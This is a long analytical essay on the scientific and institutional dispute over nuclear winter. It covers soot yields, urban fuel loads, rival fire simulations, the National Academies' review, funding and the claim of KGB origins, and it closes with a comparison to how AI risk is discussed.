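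The National Academies point out that a yield of 20 grams is high compared with those measured in fires. A recent compilation recommends 7.7 grams for burning buildings, which would raise the required fuel to 500 kilograms per square metre. Forest fires yield only about 0.5 grams. Oil burning on the sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill yielded 39 to 53 grams, so a district with large fuel stores could exceed Toon's figure.

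The same formula gives the amount of soot different cities would produce. The figures in the table are for 100 fires of 13 square kilometres each, assuming all the fuel burns.

| Fuel loading | Kilograms per square metre | Soot at 20 g/kg | Soot at 7.7 g/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of the Los Alamos simulation | 9 | 0.24 Tg | 0.09 Tg |
| Typical US urban areas | 14–21 | 0.4–0.5 Tg | 0.1–0.2 Tg |
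| Hiroshima, 1945 | 39 | 1.0 Tg | 0.4 Tg |
| Hamburg, 1943 | 146–195 | 3.8–5.1 Tg | 1.5–1.9 Tg |

A war with "100 Hiroshima-size bombs" would therefore produce about 1 Tg of soot, not 5 Tg, if the cities held only as much fuel as Hiroshima did. To produce 5 Tg, the cities would need fuel loadings like those of Hamburg, where conventional bombing caused a firestorm. Robock's group acknowledged this dependence in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, which attributes the large climate changes partly to the "quite high" fuel loadings of modern cities.

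That could be true of some districts. Toon's group estimated fuel from population, using 11 tonnes per person in the developed world and adjusting the figure for other regions. At 11 tonnes, 190 kilograms per square metre corresponds to about 17,000 people per square kilometre, and the most crowded parts of large cities exceed that. But fuel per person varies widely. A study of Washington, D.C., found between 3 and 38 tonnes, depending on land use.

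Surveys of buildings offer a rough check. In the early 1990s, researchers found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor in homes in Kanpur, India. If five-storey buildings with this much fuel on each floor cover 40 percent of the ground, the district has 60 kilograms per square metre of land. The buildings would need 16 storeys to reach 190 kilograms. The survey covered only 35 residential buildings, and a real district also has shops, warehouses, vehicles and fuel tanks, so 60 kilograms is not an upper limit. Still, the estimate suggests that 5 Tg represents attacks on unusually fuel-rich districts more than on ordinary dense housing.

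### The Los Alamos simulation

Reisner's group tried to calculate how high the soot would rise instead of assuming a height. They started with the growth of the fireball, then simulated the fire with HIGRAD-FIRETEC, a model of how flames, fuel and wind affect one another, and passed the resulting soot to a global climate model. Simulating 40 minutes of burning took about 96 hours on 5,000 processors.

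The group simulated a fire at a site in Atlanta, Georgia. They mapped the fuel there from satellite images, and it averaged about 9 kilograms per square metre. They assumed a stable, dry atmosphere and a surface wind of 6 metres per second. They ran one version in which the buildings stayed standing and another, which the National Academies consider more realistic, in which the blast turned some of them to rubble. The fire was weaker and spread less in the version with rubble.

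When scaled up to 100 bombs, the version without rubble produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. Reisner's figures for the rubble version imply that about 0.2 Tg out of 3.2 Tg, or 6 percent, had reached the stratosphere after 40 minutes. This share is close to that in the 1983 TTAPS baseline, which put about 8 percent of the soot from city fires directly into the stratosphere, according to the National Academies.

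In the climate model, the Los Alamos soot had a statistically significant effect on global surface temperature only in the first five years. The effect was much smaller than in earlier studies and strongest in the high Arctic. Reisner and colleagues concluded that significant global cooling from such a war was "highly unlikely".

The site had little fuel but produced nearly as much soot as the 5 Tg in the usual scenario, because Reisner's group let all the carbon in the burned fuel turn into soot. The National Academies treat this as a yield of 1,000 grams per kilogram, 50 times Toon's figure. With Toon's yield, the same 100 fires would have made about 0.07 Tg.

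Reisner's group therefore had good reason to call their soot estimate an upper bound for the fuel they used, but it is not an upper bound for every city. Assuming a higher soot yield adds soot without making the fire hotter, whereas more fuel adds both soot and the heat that lifts it. A simulation of a lightly built area can't show how high the soot would rise from a district with 20 times as much fuel.

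### The exchange of 2019

Robock, Toon and Bardeen made this objection in a published comment in 2019. They identified the site as the area around the East Lake country club and estimated that it held only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre. They also objected that the fire had not become a firestorm. Their objection to the site is the most damaging criticism of the 2018 study, because a golf course is a poor substitute for the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city.

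The standard criteria for a firestorm support them. According to the National Academies, at least half the structures must burn at once over more than 1.3 square kilometres, with at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre and a wind below 3.6 metres per second. The Atlanta site had less than a quarter of the necessary fuel, and the wind was too strong. However, researchers derived these criteria from a handful of wartime fires, and the minimum fuel loading is one estimate for Hiroshima.

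The National Academies committee knew of no study of the climate effects of firestorms, including those by Robock's side, that had applied these criteria. Most studies assumed that every bomb would start a firestorm or other mass fire, which the committee considered unlikely. The fire in Nagasaki burned only about a quarter of the area that burned in Hiroshima. The likely reasons include less available fuel, gaps that stopped the fire from spreading, and hills that shielded part of the city from the bomb's heat.

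Reisner's group replied with two more simulations, one with about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre and the other with 726. The larger amount produced a firestorm, but apparently did not lift a much greater share of the soot into the stratosphere. If that result is right, more fuel alone would not justify the usual estimate. However, only about a tenth of the fuel seems to have burned during the run, possibly because too little oxygen reached the middle of the fire.

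The simulation covered only 40 minutes, which is another reason for doubt. The Hamburg fire peaked two to three hours after the bombing and burned for five or six hours, and the Hiroshima fire followed a similar course, so the simulation may have missed the period when the plume is strongest.

Reisner's group also argued, without relying on Atlanta, that Indian and Pakistani cities should burn less readily than the wooden houses of Hiroshima because they contain a lot of concrete. This is reasonable for the walls of buildings, but less so for their contents. Movable contents made up 88 percent of the fuel in the offices that researchers surveyed in Kanpur. Collapsing concrete might bury some of this fuel and keep it from burning, but according to the National Academies, researchers do not know how well buried fuel burns.

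### Livermore gets both results

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman's group at Livermore also tested how much the disagreement depended on fuel. They simulated individual fire plumes with a weather model, then put the soot into a global atmospheric model.

Their main case assumed 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, all of which burned. They also assumed flat ground, evenly spread fuel and a Hiroshima-like fire from each of the 100 bombs, which they described as the worst case. The fires released 5 Tg of soot, which rose high enough to affect the climate. According to ZME Science, the world would cool by 1 to 1.5°C, and the cooling could be three times that caused by the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines.

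With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, close to the figure for Atlanta, the plumes left their soot in the lower and middle troposphere. In the global model, this soot disappeared quickly and had no worldwide effect.

The energy of the fires helps explain the difference. A kilogram of dry wood releases 18.6 megajoules. With 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, a fire covering 13 square kilometres releases about 600 times as much energy as the 15-kiloton bomb that started it. With 10 kilograms per square metre, it releases about 40 times as much. The burning city therefore supplies nearly all the energy that lifts the smoke, and the bomb affects the climate mainly by starting the fire.

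Wagman's study is the best evidence that fuel accounts for much of the disagreement between Robock's and Reisner's groups, because one set of models gave both kinds of result. It doesn't show which fuel loading is right. The plume model didn't remove any soot as the smoke rose, so all 5 Tg entered the global model. The Livermore result for dense cities is therefore probably too severe, by an amount that depends on how much soot rain would remove from the plume.

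### Why moisture matters

Hot air from a fire rises until it is no warmer than the air around it. As it rises, it cools and its water vapour condenses, releasing heat that pushes the plume higher. Condensing one gram of vapour warms a kilogram of air by about 2.5°C. In a humid climate, a kilogram of air near the ground can contain more than 15 grams of vapour, so condensation can supply tens of degrees of warming over the whole ascent.

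The National Academies report that several recent studies agree this effect can add kilometres to a plume's height. In Wagman's simulations, halving the moisture in the air greatly reduced the height of the smoke. Wind also affects the height by mixing cooler air into the plume. A broad fire sends smoke higher than a long, narrow one of the same area because less outside air reaches the middle of its plume.

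The dry air and fairly strong wind in the Los Alamos simulation would both have kept the smoke down. So even if the estimate of Atlanta's fuel was fair, the simulated plume could have been lower than it would be on a humid, calm day. A war in the dry season or in a strong wind would be closer to Reisner's conditions.

Moisture can also remove soot through rain. Fresh soot repels water, so rain removes it easily only after it has acquired a coating that attracts water. In one set of wildfire smoke measurements, this change had a characteristic time of 29 hours. A strong plume rises within minutes or hours, so much of its soot could pass through the clouds before rain can easily wash it out. Soot that stops lower down may stay in damp air for days, long enough to acquire the coating. Nobody has measured how much soot rain removes from the plume of a nuclear fire.

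A simulation of the fire alone may underestimate $L$ because it leaves out later self-lofting. The smoke's initial height still matters, because smoke that starts higher has less far to rise. One estimate puts the top of the Hamburg plume at 9 to 12 kilometres. The stratosphere begins at 7 or 8 kilometres near the poles but at 16 to 18 kilometres near the Equator, so the same plume would get closer to it over Russia than over India, though soot over India would receive stronger sunlight.

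### What forest fires can show

The Australian fires of 2019–20 allow a rough estimate of $L$. The National Academies calculated that the fires produced 7.5 Tg of smoke particles, based on satellite estimates that they released about 175 Tg of carbon. Three studies estimated the mass of smoke in the stratosphere at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 Tg, an average of about 1.1 Tg.

The committee estimated that 28 percent of the smoke had reached the stratosphere, plus or minus 27 percentage points. Dividing the estimate for the stratosphere, 1.1, by the estimate for the ground, 7.5, gives only 15 percent. The committee's figure is higher because it averaged the ratio over many random combinations of the two estimates, and those with very little smoke at the ground gave very large ratios. Both figures show that forest fires can send a substantial part of their smoke into the stratosphere, but neither is precise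 enough to settle how much burning cities would send there.

Fires across the world release about 2 to 4 Tg of soot every year, nearly as much as the 5 Tg in the usual India–Pakistan scenario, without causing a nuclear winter. Reisner's group cited large forest fires in support of their conclusion. But the mass of soot alone is a poor guide to its effect on climate. Ordinary fires burn throughout the year and most of their smoke stays low, whereas the scenario puts its soot high in the air within days.

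Forest smoke is also paler than city smoke. In measurements the National Academies compiled, soot made up about a fifth of the particles from burning buildings and about 3 percent of those from temperate forests. City smoke should therefore loft itself faster than the Australian smoke did. Some nuclear studies have treated city smoke as pure soot, which these measurements don't justify.

A forest fire usually advances along a moving front, while a firestorm burns a whole area at once. Only some of the Australian fires created the storm clouds that carry smoke to great heights, and most of the prominent plumes appeared in about one week. If the committee could have separated that week from the rest of the season, its estimate of $L$ would probably have been higher. City fires would also vary, with weaker plumes from suburbs and from districts where collapsed buildings slowed the burning.

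Smoke from the smaller 2017 fires in the Pacific Northwest, including western Canada, also reached the stratosphere. The National Academies gave these fires less weight than the Australian ones. Neither event measures how much soot a burning city would produce.

### The National Academies weigh the evidence

In its 2025 review, the National Academies committee described four scenarios: a strategic exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, a more moderate exchange of 400, a war between regional powers using 150, and a single explosion. The committee assumed that countries would use only about half of their stockpiles and keep the rest to deter or fight others.

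According to its summary, the committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the consequences of these four wars. Any such estimate would span a wide range. For example, if each of the 150 warheads in the regional war lit a fire of 13 square kilometres, the fuel loadings and soot yields in the table of cities would give between 0.14 and 7.6 Tg of soot, before any losses on the way to the stratosphere.

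The committee's view of the evidence varied a great deal from one step to the next.

| Step | Better understood | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The war | Current stockpiles are far smaller than in the 1980s | Number of explosions, targets, season and weather |
| Ignition | Heat and blast damage both start fires | Their relative importance, and the effect of terrain and rubble |
| Fuel | Forests and other wild land | Cities and industrial areas, especially how they differ across the world |
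| Soot yield | Forest fires | City fires, and how much of their smoke is soot |
| Plume rise | How air rises above a fire of known size and heat | How the size and heat of a city fire change over time |
| Removal | Rain clears the lower air, and particles last much longer in the stratosphere | How much soot rain removes from the plume |
| Climate | The general response to a known layer of smoke | Effects on clouds, rainfall and ocean currents |

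The committee criticised assumptions on both sides. It considered the soot yield usually assumed in nuclear studies high compared with measured fires, and it doubted that every bomb would start a mass fire. It called Reisner's assumption that all the carbon became soot a worst case. It also found that existing fire models, including the Los Alamos model and its rivals, lacked the detail to predict how a city would burn.

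The committee did not say whether Robock's or Reisner's group was right. The gaps in the table suggest a good reason, since choosing between them would require fuel loadings and soot yields that nobody has measured well enough. A choice based on the available data would have depended mostly on which cities the committee assumed would burn. The committee also declined to rank its recommendations, citing the number of disciplines and agencies involved.

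The National Academies' main proposal was a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run their models with the same inputs. Climate scientists already do this to find out whether forecasts differ because of the data or the models. The projects would cover each step, from weapons and fires to crops and food. Each project would pass a low and a high estimate to the next, so that researchers could test the response to both.

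Comparing models under the same conditions would be especially useful for fires. Reisner and Wagman used different models, fuel loadings and weather, so researchers can't tell from the published results how much each contributed to the disagreement. They could separate these effects by using both models to simulate a fire in the same district with the same weather.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

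Better surveys of fuel in cities should come first, because fuel affects how much soot forms and how high it rises. Researchers could begin with likely targets in South Asia, Russia, China and the United States, and measure the fuel in shops, vehicles and industrial stockpiles as well as homes. *Urban Fuel Loads in Potential Nuclear Targets* describes a start on this work. The method sorts buildings in target cities by land use, assigns each type a fuel loading from earlier surveys, and uses the result in a weather model that simulates the spread of the fire and the production of soot.

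The surveys also need to cover the areas that would be bombed. A citywide average is of little use for a strike on the business district, and data from that district are a poor guide to a strike on an airfield outside the city. Military planners would have to help define realistic targets, as the committee recommended.

Next, researchers need to measure the yields of soot and pale organic smoke from burning buildings. Small indoor fires give widely varying results because ventilation changes how completely the fuel burns. Larger test fires could include modern plastics, furniture and concrete structures, some intact and some collapsed. When real fires spread into towns, aircraft could sample the smoke to measure how dark it is and how quickly the soot begins to attract water.

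Fire modellers could also test their models against past city fires. Given each city's fuel, weather and terrain, the models should reproduce the height of the Hamburg plume and the much wider burning in Hiroshima than in Nagasaki. The wartime records are incomplete, so a good match would not prove a model right. But a model that can't produce a firestorm in Hamburg, or that produces one in every city, should carry little weight in estimates of how much soot a future war would send into the stratosphere.

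## How far did institutions and money shape the dispute?

The dispute over soot is between Robock and Toon, who work at universities, and Reisner's group at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. In his 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, the historian Andrew Ross argued that this division goes back to the 1980s. By his account, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that a nuclear war would probably disrupt the climate severely, and scientists at the weapons laboratories have replied that it probably would not. He attributes the difference to institutional interests, since the laboratories benefit from building first-strike weapons, which are harder to justify if a first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests.

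Ross concedes that neither side was politically neutral and that criticism of the civilian scientists can be fair. He thinks incentives affect how scientists judge uncertain evidence, which is plausible. This can be tested against the studies of the 1980s. If he is right, the weapons laboratories should have reported milder effects than civilian scientists did.

### What the weapons laboratories found

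Livermore studied the problem before the public had heard of it. Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983) examined a war of about 5,300 megatons in *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*. Their report was dated 15 August 1983, eleven weeks before Sagan's article in *Parade*. They calculated that such a war could cut the visible light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more. Large areas of mid-latitude land would cool by 5 to 30°C, depending on their distance from the ocean. The upper troposphere would warm by 30 to 50°C, which would suppress the rain that normally removes smoke. They described the results as "in qualitative accord" with those of the TTAPS group.

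The Livermore scientists had read the TTAPS draft and started from its estimate of smoke, so their work was not independent confirmation. But they examined that estimate critically. The draft estimated 350 Tg of smoke from ordinary city fires in a 10,000-megaton war, and they used 150 Tg for their smaller war. They thought the draft might have overstated the fuel loading by a factor of two and the smoke per tonne of fuel by up to a factor of ten. They also gave reasons why the effects could be larger, such as more complete burning and less rain.

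They considered the 150 Tg figure uncertain by a factor of at least five, giving a range of at least 30 to 750 Tg, or from modest dimming to near darkness. A scientist who wanted a mild or a severe result could have found it within that range, so Ross is right that interests could have influenced the result.

The laboratory marked the report as internal and barred outside distribution without its consent. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a reprint of a National Security Archive text, describes it as only recently released. The Energy Department at first withheld the scientists' names. Michael MacCracken, one of the study's leaders, had been a doctoral student of Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, but the public knew much more about Teller's doubts than about the study. This may have made the laboratory look more uniformly hostile to the theory than it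 was.

MacCracken sounded much more sceptical four months later, in reviewing a draft of the National Academies' first report on the subject. In his letter from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (1983), he objected that the opening chapters equated a 6,500-megaton war with 200 Tg of smoke and hardly mentioned the uncertainty. Throughout the text, he asked for "would" to be changed to "could", and he rejected the suggestion that every nuclear war would be global suicide. He also complained that the draft dismissed processes that might reduce the effects while quantifying everything else. Yet he wrote that he did not want the problem to seem less important, and that with plausible assumptions it "could be quite serious".

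MacCracken's employer may explain some of this caution, but most of his objections would have been good ones wherever he worked. The Academies' report a year later gave a wide range for the smoke. His letter is compatible with the internal study, since a cooling of up to 30°C can be possible but very uncertain. Someone who read only the letter might have taken him for an opponent of the theory.

The later studies don't follow Ross's pattern either. Scouras and colleagues list four that were consistent with the early TTAPS predictions and three that found less severe cooling. Most came from groups involved in the tests of the 1980s. The others include studies led by Alan Robock (then at the University of Maryland), Steven Ghan (Livermore) and Barrie Pittock (Australia).

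| Lead scientists | Institution | Funder | Cooling compared with TTAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robock | University of Maryland | National Science Foundation | Consistent |
| Thompson | NCAR | Defense Nuclear Agency | Consistent |
| MacCracken and Walton | Livermore | Energy Department | Consistent |
| Malone | Los Alamos | Energy Department | Consistent |
| Covey | NCAR | National Science Foundation | Less severe |
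| Ghan | Livermore | Energy Department | Less severe |
| Pittock | Australia | Australian government | Less severe |

Two of the three studies from weapons laboratories are in the severe group, compared with two of the four from elsewhere. Seven studies are too few to establish a trend, and the sorting is rough. Covey's study counts as less severe even though land under the smoke cooled by 25°C in its July simulation. MacCracken and Walton also worked on Ghan's study, so they appear in both groups.

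In the 1980s, a scientist's employer did not reliably predict how much cooling they calculated. Six of the seven studies started from an assumed amount of smoke, so the modellers had little opportunity to choose cities or fuel loadings to suit a preferred result. They still had to decide how to represent rain and the movement of smoke. Malone's group at Los Alamos strengthened the theory by showing that sunlight would lift soot above the rain, while Thompson and Schneider at NCAR, a civilian centre, forecast a milder "nuclear autumn".

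### Who paid for the research

The Defense and Energy Departments, which were responsible for nuclear weapons, paid for most American research on nuclear winter in the 1980s. In *Nuclear Winter*, the US General Accounting Office (1986), which audits the government for Congress, put federal spending at about $3.5 million in fiscal year 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986. The two departments each provided $2.5 million of the 1986 total, and the National Science Foundation provided the other $0.5 million.

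These sponsors did not get reassuring answers. The Pentagon requested and paid for the National Academies' study, which called severe climatic effects a clear possibility. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency also paid a consulting firm, Palomar Corporation, for the study that cast doubt on civil defence plans.

The size of the budget probably mattered more than its source. The scientists who drafted the government's research plan considered adding up to $50 million over five years. For 1986, their middle option would have added $4 million and their largest $10.5 million. Instead, the agencies had to divert $2 million from other programmes. Observing a single large fire could cost $400,000 to $1 million, and some scientists doubted that the remaining money would support useful work on large fires. The theory most needed measurements of smoke from such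 fires, and forty years later the National Academies still listed the soot from city fires among the main uncertainties.

The 1986 plan also left out biological effects, which officials at the White House science office considered secondary. The office, which chaired the research programme, objected to a draft of the auditors' report because it thought discussing the policy implications gave the theory more validity than it deserved. The auditors disagreed and kept the discussion. This supports Ross's argument better than the climate results do, because it shows officials trying to limit what people concluded from the research.

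Funding sources changed after the Cold War. According to Scouras and colleagues, the first studies of a war between India and Pakistan relied on National Science Foundation grants that were not specifically for nuclear winter. A disarmament task force in the Swiss foreign ministry and Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons later paid for two European studies. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, supported Robock and Toon. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, funded both Reisner's study at Los Alamos and Wagman's at Livermore.

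Ross could cite this division as evidence that the laboratories serve their sponsor, and a critic of nuclear winter could make the same argument about scientists funded by opponents of nuclear weapons. Wagman's Livermore study fits neither argument well, because his group used money from the weapons agency and found that burning dense cities could cool the world. Ross cites the Los Alamos study as the laboratories' return to the subject but not the Livermore one.

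Funding helps explain what each side studied. The Open Philanthropy grant led to work on oceans, fisheries, crops and the world economy, most of which starts from an assumed mass of soot in the stratosphere. The weapons laboratories, which had large computers and knew a lot about explosions, simulated the fires. As a result, the scientists who knew most about the effects of soot were often not the ones calculating how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

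Ross adds that the laboratories do not collaborate with civilian scientists, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. If so, collaboration is worse than in the 1980s, when Los Alamos worked closely with NCAR scientists to improve NCAR's model, and Livermore's 1983 team included Robert Cess, a consultant from a state university. Errors are harder to find when the groups work separately, because each checks its own choices and learns of the other's only after publication.

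### Interests and assumptions

In September 2023 Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, spoke to the committee preparing the National Academies' new review. A member asked him how soot settles back to the ground. Dubey answered briefly and then turned to national security. He suggested that fear of using nuclear weapons would restrain the United States, which he called "science-driven", more than other nations, and he asked scientists to be "very even handed". In 1985 Wohlstetter had raised the same worry about one-sided restraint.

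Ross replies that a scientist who prefers moderate estimates regardless of the evidence is not impartial. That is a good point, and it applies equally to scientists who prefer alarming estimates. He also suggests that preserving a first-strike posture is an "abiding objective" of the laboratories' scientists, but an impromptu answer by one of them is weak evidence for that.

The scientists' modelling choices are better evidence, and they are mixed. Reisner's choice of a lightly built site favoured a mild result, but his group's very high soot yield favoured a severe one. Toon's group also assumed a high yield, yet in 1983 the TTAPS group, which included Toon, had assumed a low one for firestorms. Predicting these assumptions from the scientists' employers would often have given the wrong answer.

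A study's funding is a reason to check the assumptions that favour the sponsor, but it cannot show whether they are correct. If Los Alamos assumed 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre and surveyors find 100 in the centre of Karachi, the result is wrong for Karachi whatever the motive, and an estimate of 100 is right even if a disarmament group paid for it. Wagman's group ran one set of models with both high and low fuel loadings, which is what Ross's argument should lead people to want.

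### Sagan, Teller and the Marshall Institute

Teller had spent his career on nuclear weapons, but the possibility that they could seriously change the climate had never occurred to him, according to Portside. The TTAPS findings surprised him, and he looked for ways to refute or weaken them. Livermore staff helped him with the critical article he published in *Nature* in 1984. He was promoting Reagan's missile defence programme at the time, and Sagan, whom he called a "propagandizer", was one of its best-known opponents.

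Ross (2022), in *An Icy Feud in Planetary Science*, traces the quarrel between Teller and Sagan to different ideas of what science is for. Teller wanted it to serve the nation and valued military and corporate power as a means of controlling the environment. Sagan thought on the scale of civilisation and the planet. Each later discussed global warming in nearly the same terms as nuclear winter. These differences explain why they cared so much about the question, and why each found some uncertainties more troubling than others.

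The feud between Sagan and Teller was also personal, and it outlasted the debate over nuclear winter. Pomeroy, a science writer, quotes Teller at 90, two years after Sagan's death, saying "He was a nobody!" Yet according to Morrison's *Carl Sagan & Edward Teller*, the two agreed on defending the Earth against asteroids, though neither would admit it in public. They could evidently agree about a danger to the planet when American nuclear strategy did not depend on the conclusion.

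Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, historians of science, give a wider account of the opposition in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which describes a small group of physicists who defended Cold War policy and later disputed the evidence on environmental problems. Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of the book's argument, names Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and Teller as opponents of the nuclear winter research who also disliked Sagan. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, is a different person from Russell Seitz, who attacked the theory in *The National Interest*. In 1984 Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which supported missile defence and later became a prominent source of doubt about global warming.

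This account explains the intensity of the public opposition better than it explains the scientific revision. Schneider, who helped lower the estimates, campaigned for action on global warming, so he was hardly hostile to environmental warnings. S. Fred Singer does fit that description, since he became one of the best-known sceptics of human-caused warming. But Singer was right that infrared heat from the smoke would reduce the cooling, and modellers would have needed that correction even if his motives had been purely political.

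Critics, for their part, say nuclear winter was disarmament advocacy from the start. Russell Seitz's blog VVattsUpWithThat quotes a description of the TTAPS manuscript as "a political document rather than a scientific document". It also attributes to Al Gore, who was sympathetic to environmental science, the view that the theory was "too uncertain to justify changing strategic doctrine". Some of the quotations Seitz published in 1986 did not hold up when checked, so these should be treated with caution. The scientific papers themselves offer better evidence.

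Scouras and colleagues show that scientists who predict severe effects have often ended technical papers with political recommendations. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov wrote in 2007 that only nuclear disarmament would completely remove the danger. Stenke's group recommended "the delegitimization of nuclear weapons", and Mills and colleagues wrote of an "urgent need" to eliminate the danger worldwide. A calculation of cooling cannot justify such advice by itself, because it doesn't show whether disarmament would make war more or less likely. These recommendations gave opponents an easy reason to distrust the calculations, though they don't make the calculations wrong.

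Defence officials mixed science and policy too. At a congressional hearing in March 1985, Sagan complained that the Pentagon had used its review of nuclear winter to justify existing arms policies. He said the review would earn a D, or perhaps a C minus, as a paper for his graduate seminar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*. The complaint was fair, but the defence official at the hearing could have made a similar one about Sagan, who had told Congress how many warheads to keep.

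### Did the KGB invent nuclear winter?

The Soviet government used the theory to argue that even the limited nuclear war discussed by American strategists would be devastating. Its official position was that scientists had adequately proved nuclear winter. The CIA observed in a secret paper that Soviet scientists consistently reported more severe changes than Western ones. The Soviet scientists often concluded that a nuclear war of any size would wipe out humanity or reduce it to below a prehistoric level, which went well beyond their research.

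American intelligence analysts were less sure what Soviet leaders believed. The assessment in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984* drew on published material and interviews with a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. The analysts thought they understood the Soviet research fairly well but wrote that the leaders' private perceptions "are not known". Soviet propaganda alone doesn't show that the leaders considered the theory false, because a government can exploit a warning it also believes.

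More than twenty years later, Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who had defected to the United States, made a stronger accusation. He told the journalist Pete Earley that the KGB had invented nuclear winter to frighten Western Europeans out of accepting new American missiles. He said that Soviet scientists took earlier work on cooling by dust storms in the Karakum Desert and applied it to a nuclear war in Germany, and that Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had the result passed to Western peace and environmental groups. In a column for *The Times*, Matt Ridley quotes Tretyakov as saying "I was told the Soviet scientists knew this theory was completely ridiculous."

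Tretyakov was repeating what he had been told. He had no part in the operation and named no witness to it. His story also conflicts with the documented history of the idea. *Ambio* commissioned its studies of nuclear war in 1980. Even if the KGB had encouraged those studies, Crutzen and Birks began studying smoke through their work on ozone, and the TTAPS group's methods came from research on Mars and volcanoes.

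The physics also differs, since desert storms raise dust, whereas the severe cold in the 1983 calculations came from smoke. Expertise seems to have passed from American scientists to Soviet ones, the reverse of what Tretyakov described, since Soviet modellers relied on American estimates of smoke. The CIA itself linked the severity of Soviet results to simplified early American models and exaggerated American data. Scientists at Livermore, who had good reason to distrust Soviet claims, independently calculated a similar cooling.

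The story that nuclear winter had KGB origins has survived anyway. *The Kremlin's pipe dream*, in a 2025 report by the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, repeats it and alleges that Russia planned to revive the theory through television, YouTube and podcasts, ideally with the help of influential American science communicators. The service may well have good information about a recent Russian plan, but such a plan would not be evidence that the KGB invented the theory in the 1980s.

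Vladimir Aleksandrov's disappearance has encouraged such suspicions. On 31 March 1985 the Soviet climate modeller gave a talk on nuclear winter at a disarmament meeting in Córdoba, travelled to Madrid and vanished, leaving a wife and daughter. Fifteen months later, the journalist Andrew Revkin collected reports that Aleksandrov had been drinking heavily in his last known hours. By one account he had also tried to jump from a moving car. According to the Pulitzer Center, MacCracken, who knew him well, recalled that Aleksandrov had once introduced him in Moscow to an "Uncle Yuri", presumably from the KGB. The security services were therefore probably watching Aleksandrov, as they watched many Soviet scientists with foreign contacts.

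People have suggested that one side or the other kidnapped or killed Aleksandrov, or that he defected. The historian Giulia Rispoli writes in *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions*, published in il manifesto, that there is "no concrete evidence against the CIA or the KGB". MacCracken calls his disappearance a cold case. Even proof that the KGB had killed him would not change the science, because his calculations were crude by later standards and other groups have since repeated them with better models.

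## What does the case show about outsiders who redefine AI risk?

People who write about AI risk often look to the history of nuclear weapons, but few mention nuclear winter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works cover the early control of new technologies, rivalry between states, international agreements and domestic safety rules. The scientists who appear in them tend to be physicists such as Leó Szilárd and Niels Bohr, who understood the atomic bomb before most people in government did. The nuclear winter scientists, by contrast, were telling established experts about an effect those experts had overlooked for decades.

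The closest published comparison is *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 essay from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, whom the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) introduced as security experts, wrote it in response to a one-sentence statement from May 2023. In that statement, hundreds of leading figures in AI ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack thought the statement encouraged all-or-nothing thinking. They suggested that AI is more like the "uncertain and complex cascades" of a nuclear winter, and pointed to disinformation, polarisation and fake media as disruptions already under way.

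Their essay is a useful reminder that harm can spread through food, trade and institutions far from where it starts. But it makes nuclear winter sound more gradual than it would be, since in the models the land cools within days. It also compares the two dangers without discussing the scientists who warned of them.

The physicist Max Tegmark discusses both nuclear winter and AI in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015). He lists nuclear winter, the harm from radiation and the chance of an accidental war as three things that the builders of nuclear arsenals missed. He worries that military computers will make an accidental war more likely, because a machine would follow protocol where a human officer might hesitate. For strong AI, he concludes that people should plan ahead and "get things right the first time". He also writes that Reagan and Gorbachev both named nuclear winter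 research as a major reason for their arms cuts. The records don't establish that the research was a major reason, so a reader who relies on Tegmark here will expect too much from a scientific warning.

Tegmark is a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on both dangers. In August 2022 the institute gave an award to eight people for discovering and popularising nuclear winter, according to its *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022). They included Sagan, Toon and Turco but not Ackerman or Pollack, the other two TTAPS authors. Each award came with $50,000, according to Rutgers University's *Rutgers Distinguished Professor Alan Robock Receives the 2022 Future of Life Award*, and the citation credited the winners with "reducing the risk of nuclear war". Seven months later the institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems.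 More than 30,000 people signed it, according to TIME's *Max Tegmark*. By November 2025 the Future of Life Institute had reported over 65,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

The two fields also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, a large supporter of AI safety research, made a first grant of $2,982,206 for Robock and Toon's work and another of $3 million in April 2020. It filed the second under "Global Catastrophic Risks" (*Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)*). The shared donors and campaigners help explain why some people know both stories. These donors and campaigners also have a reason to remember nuclear winter as a success, because a success would be an encouraging precedent for AI.

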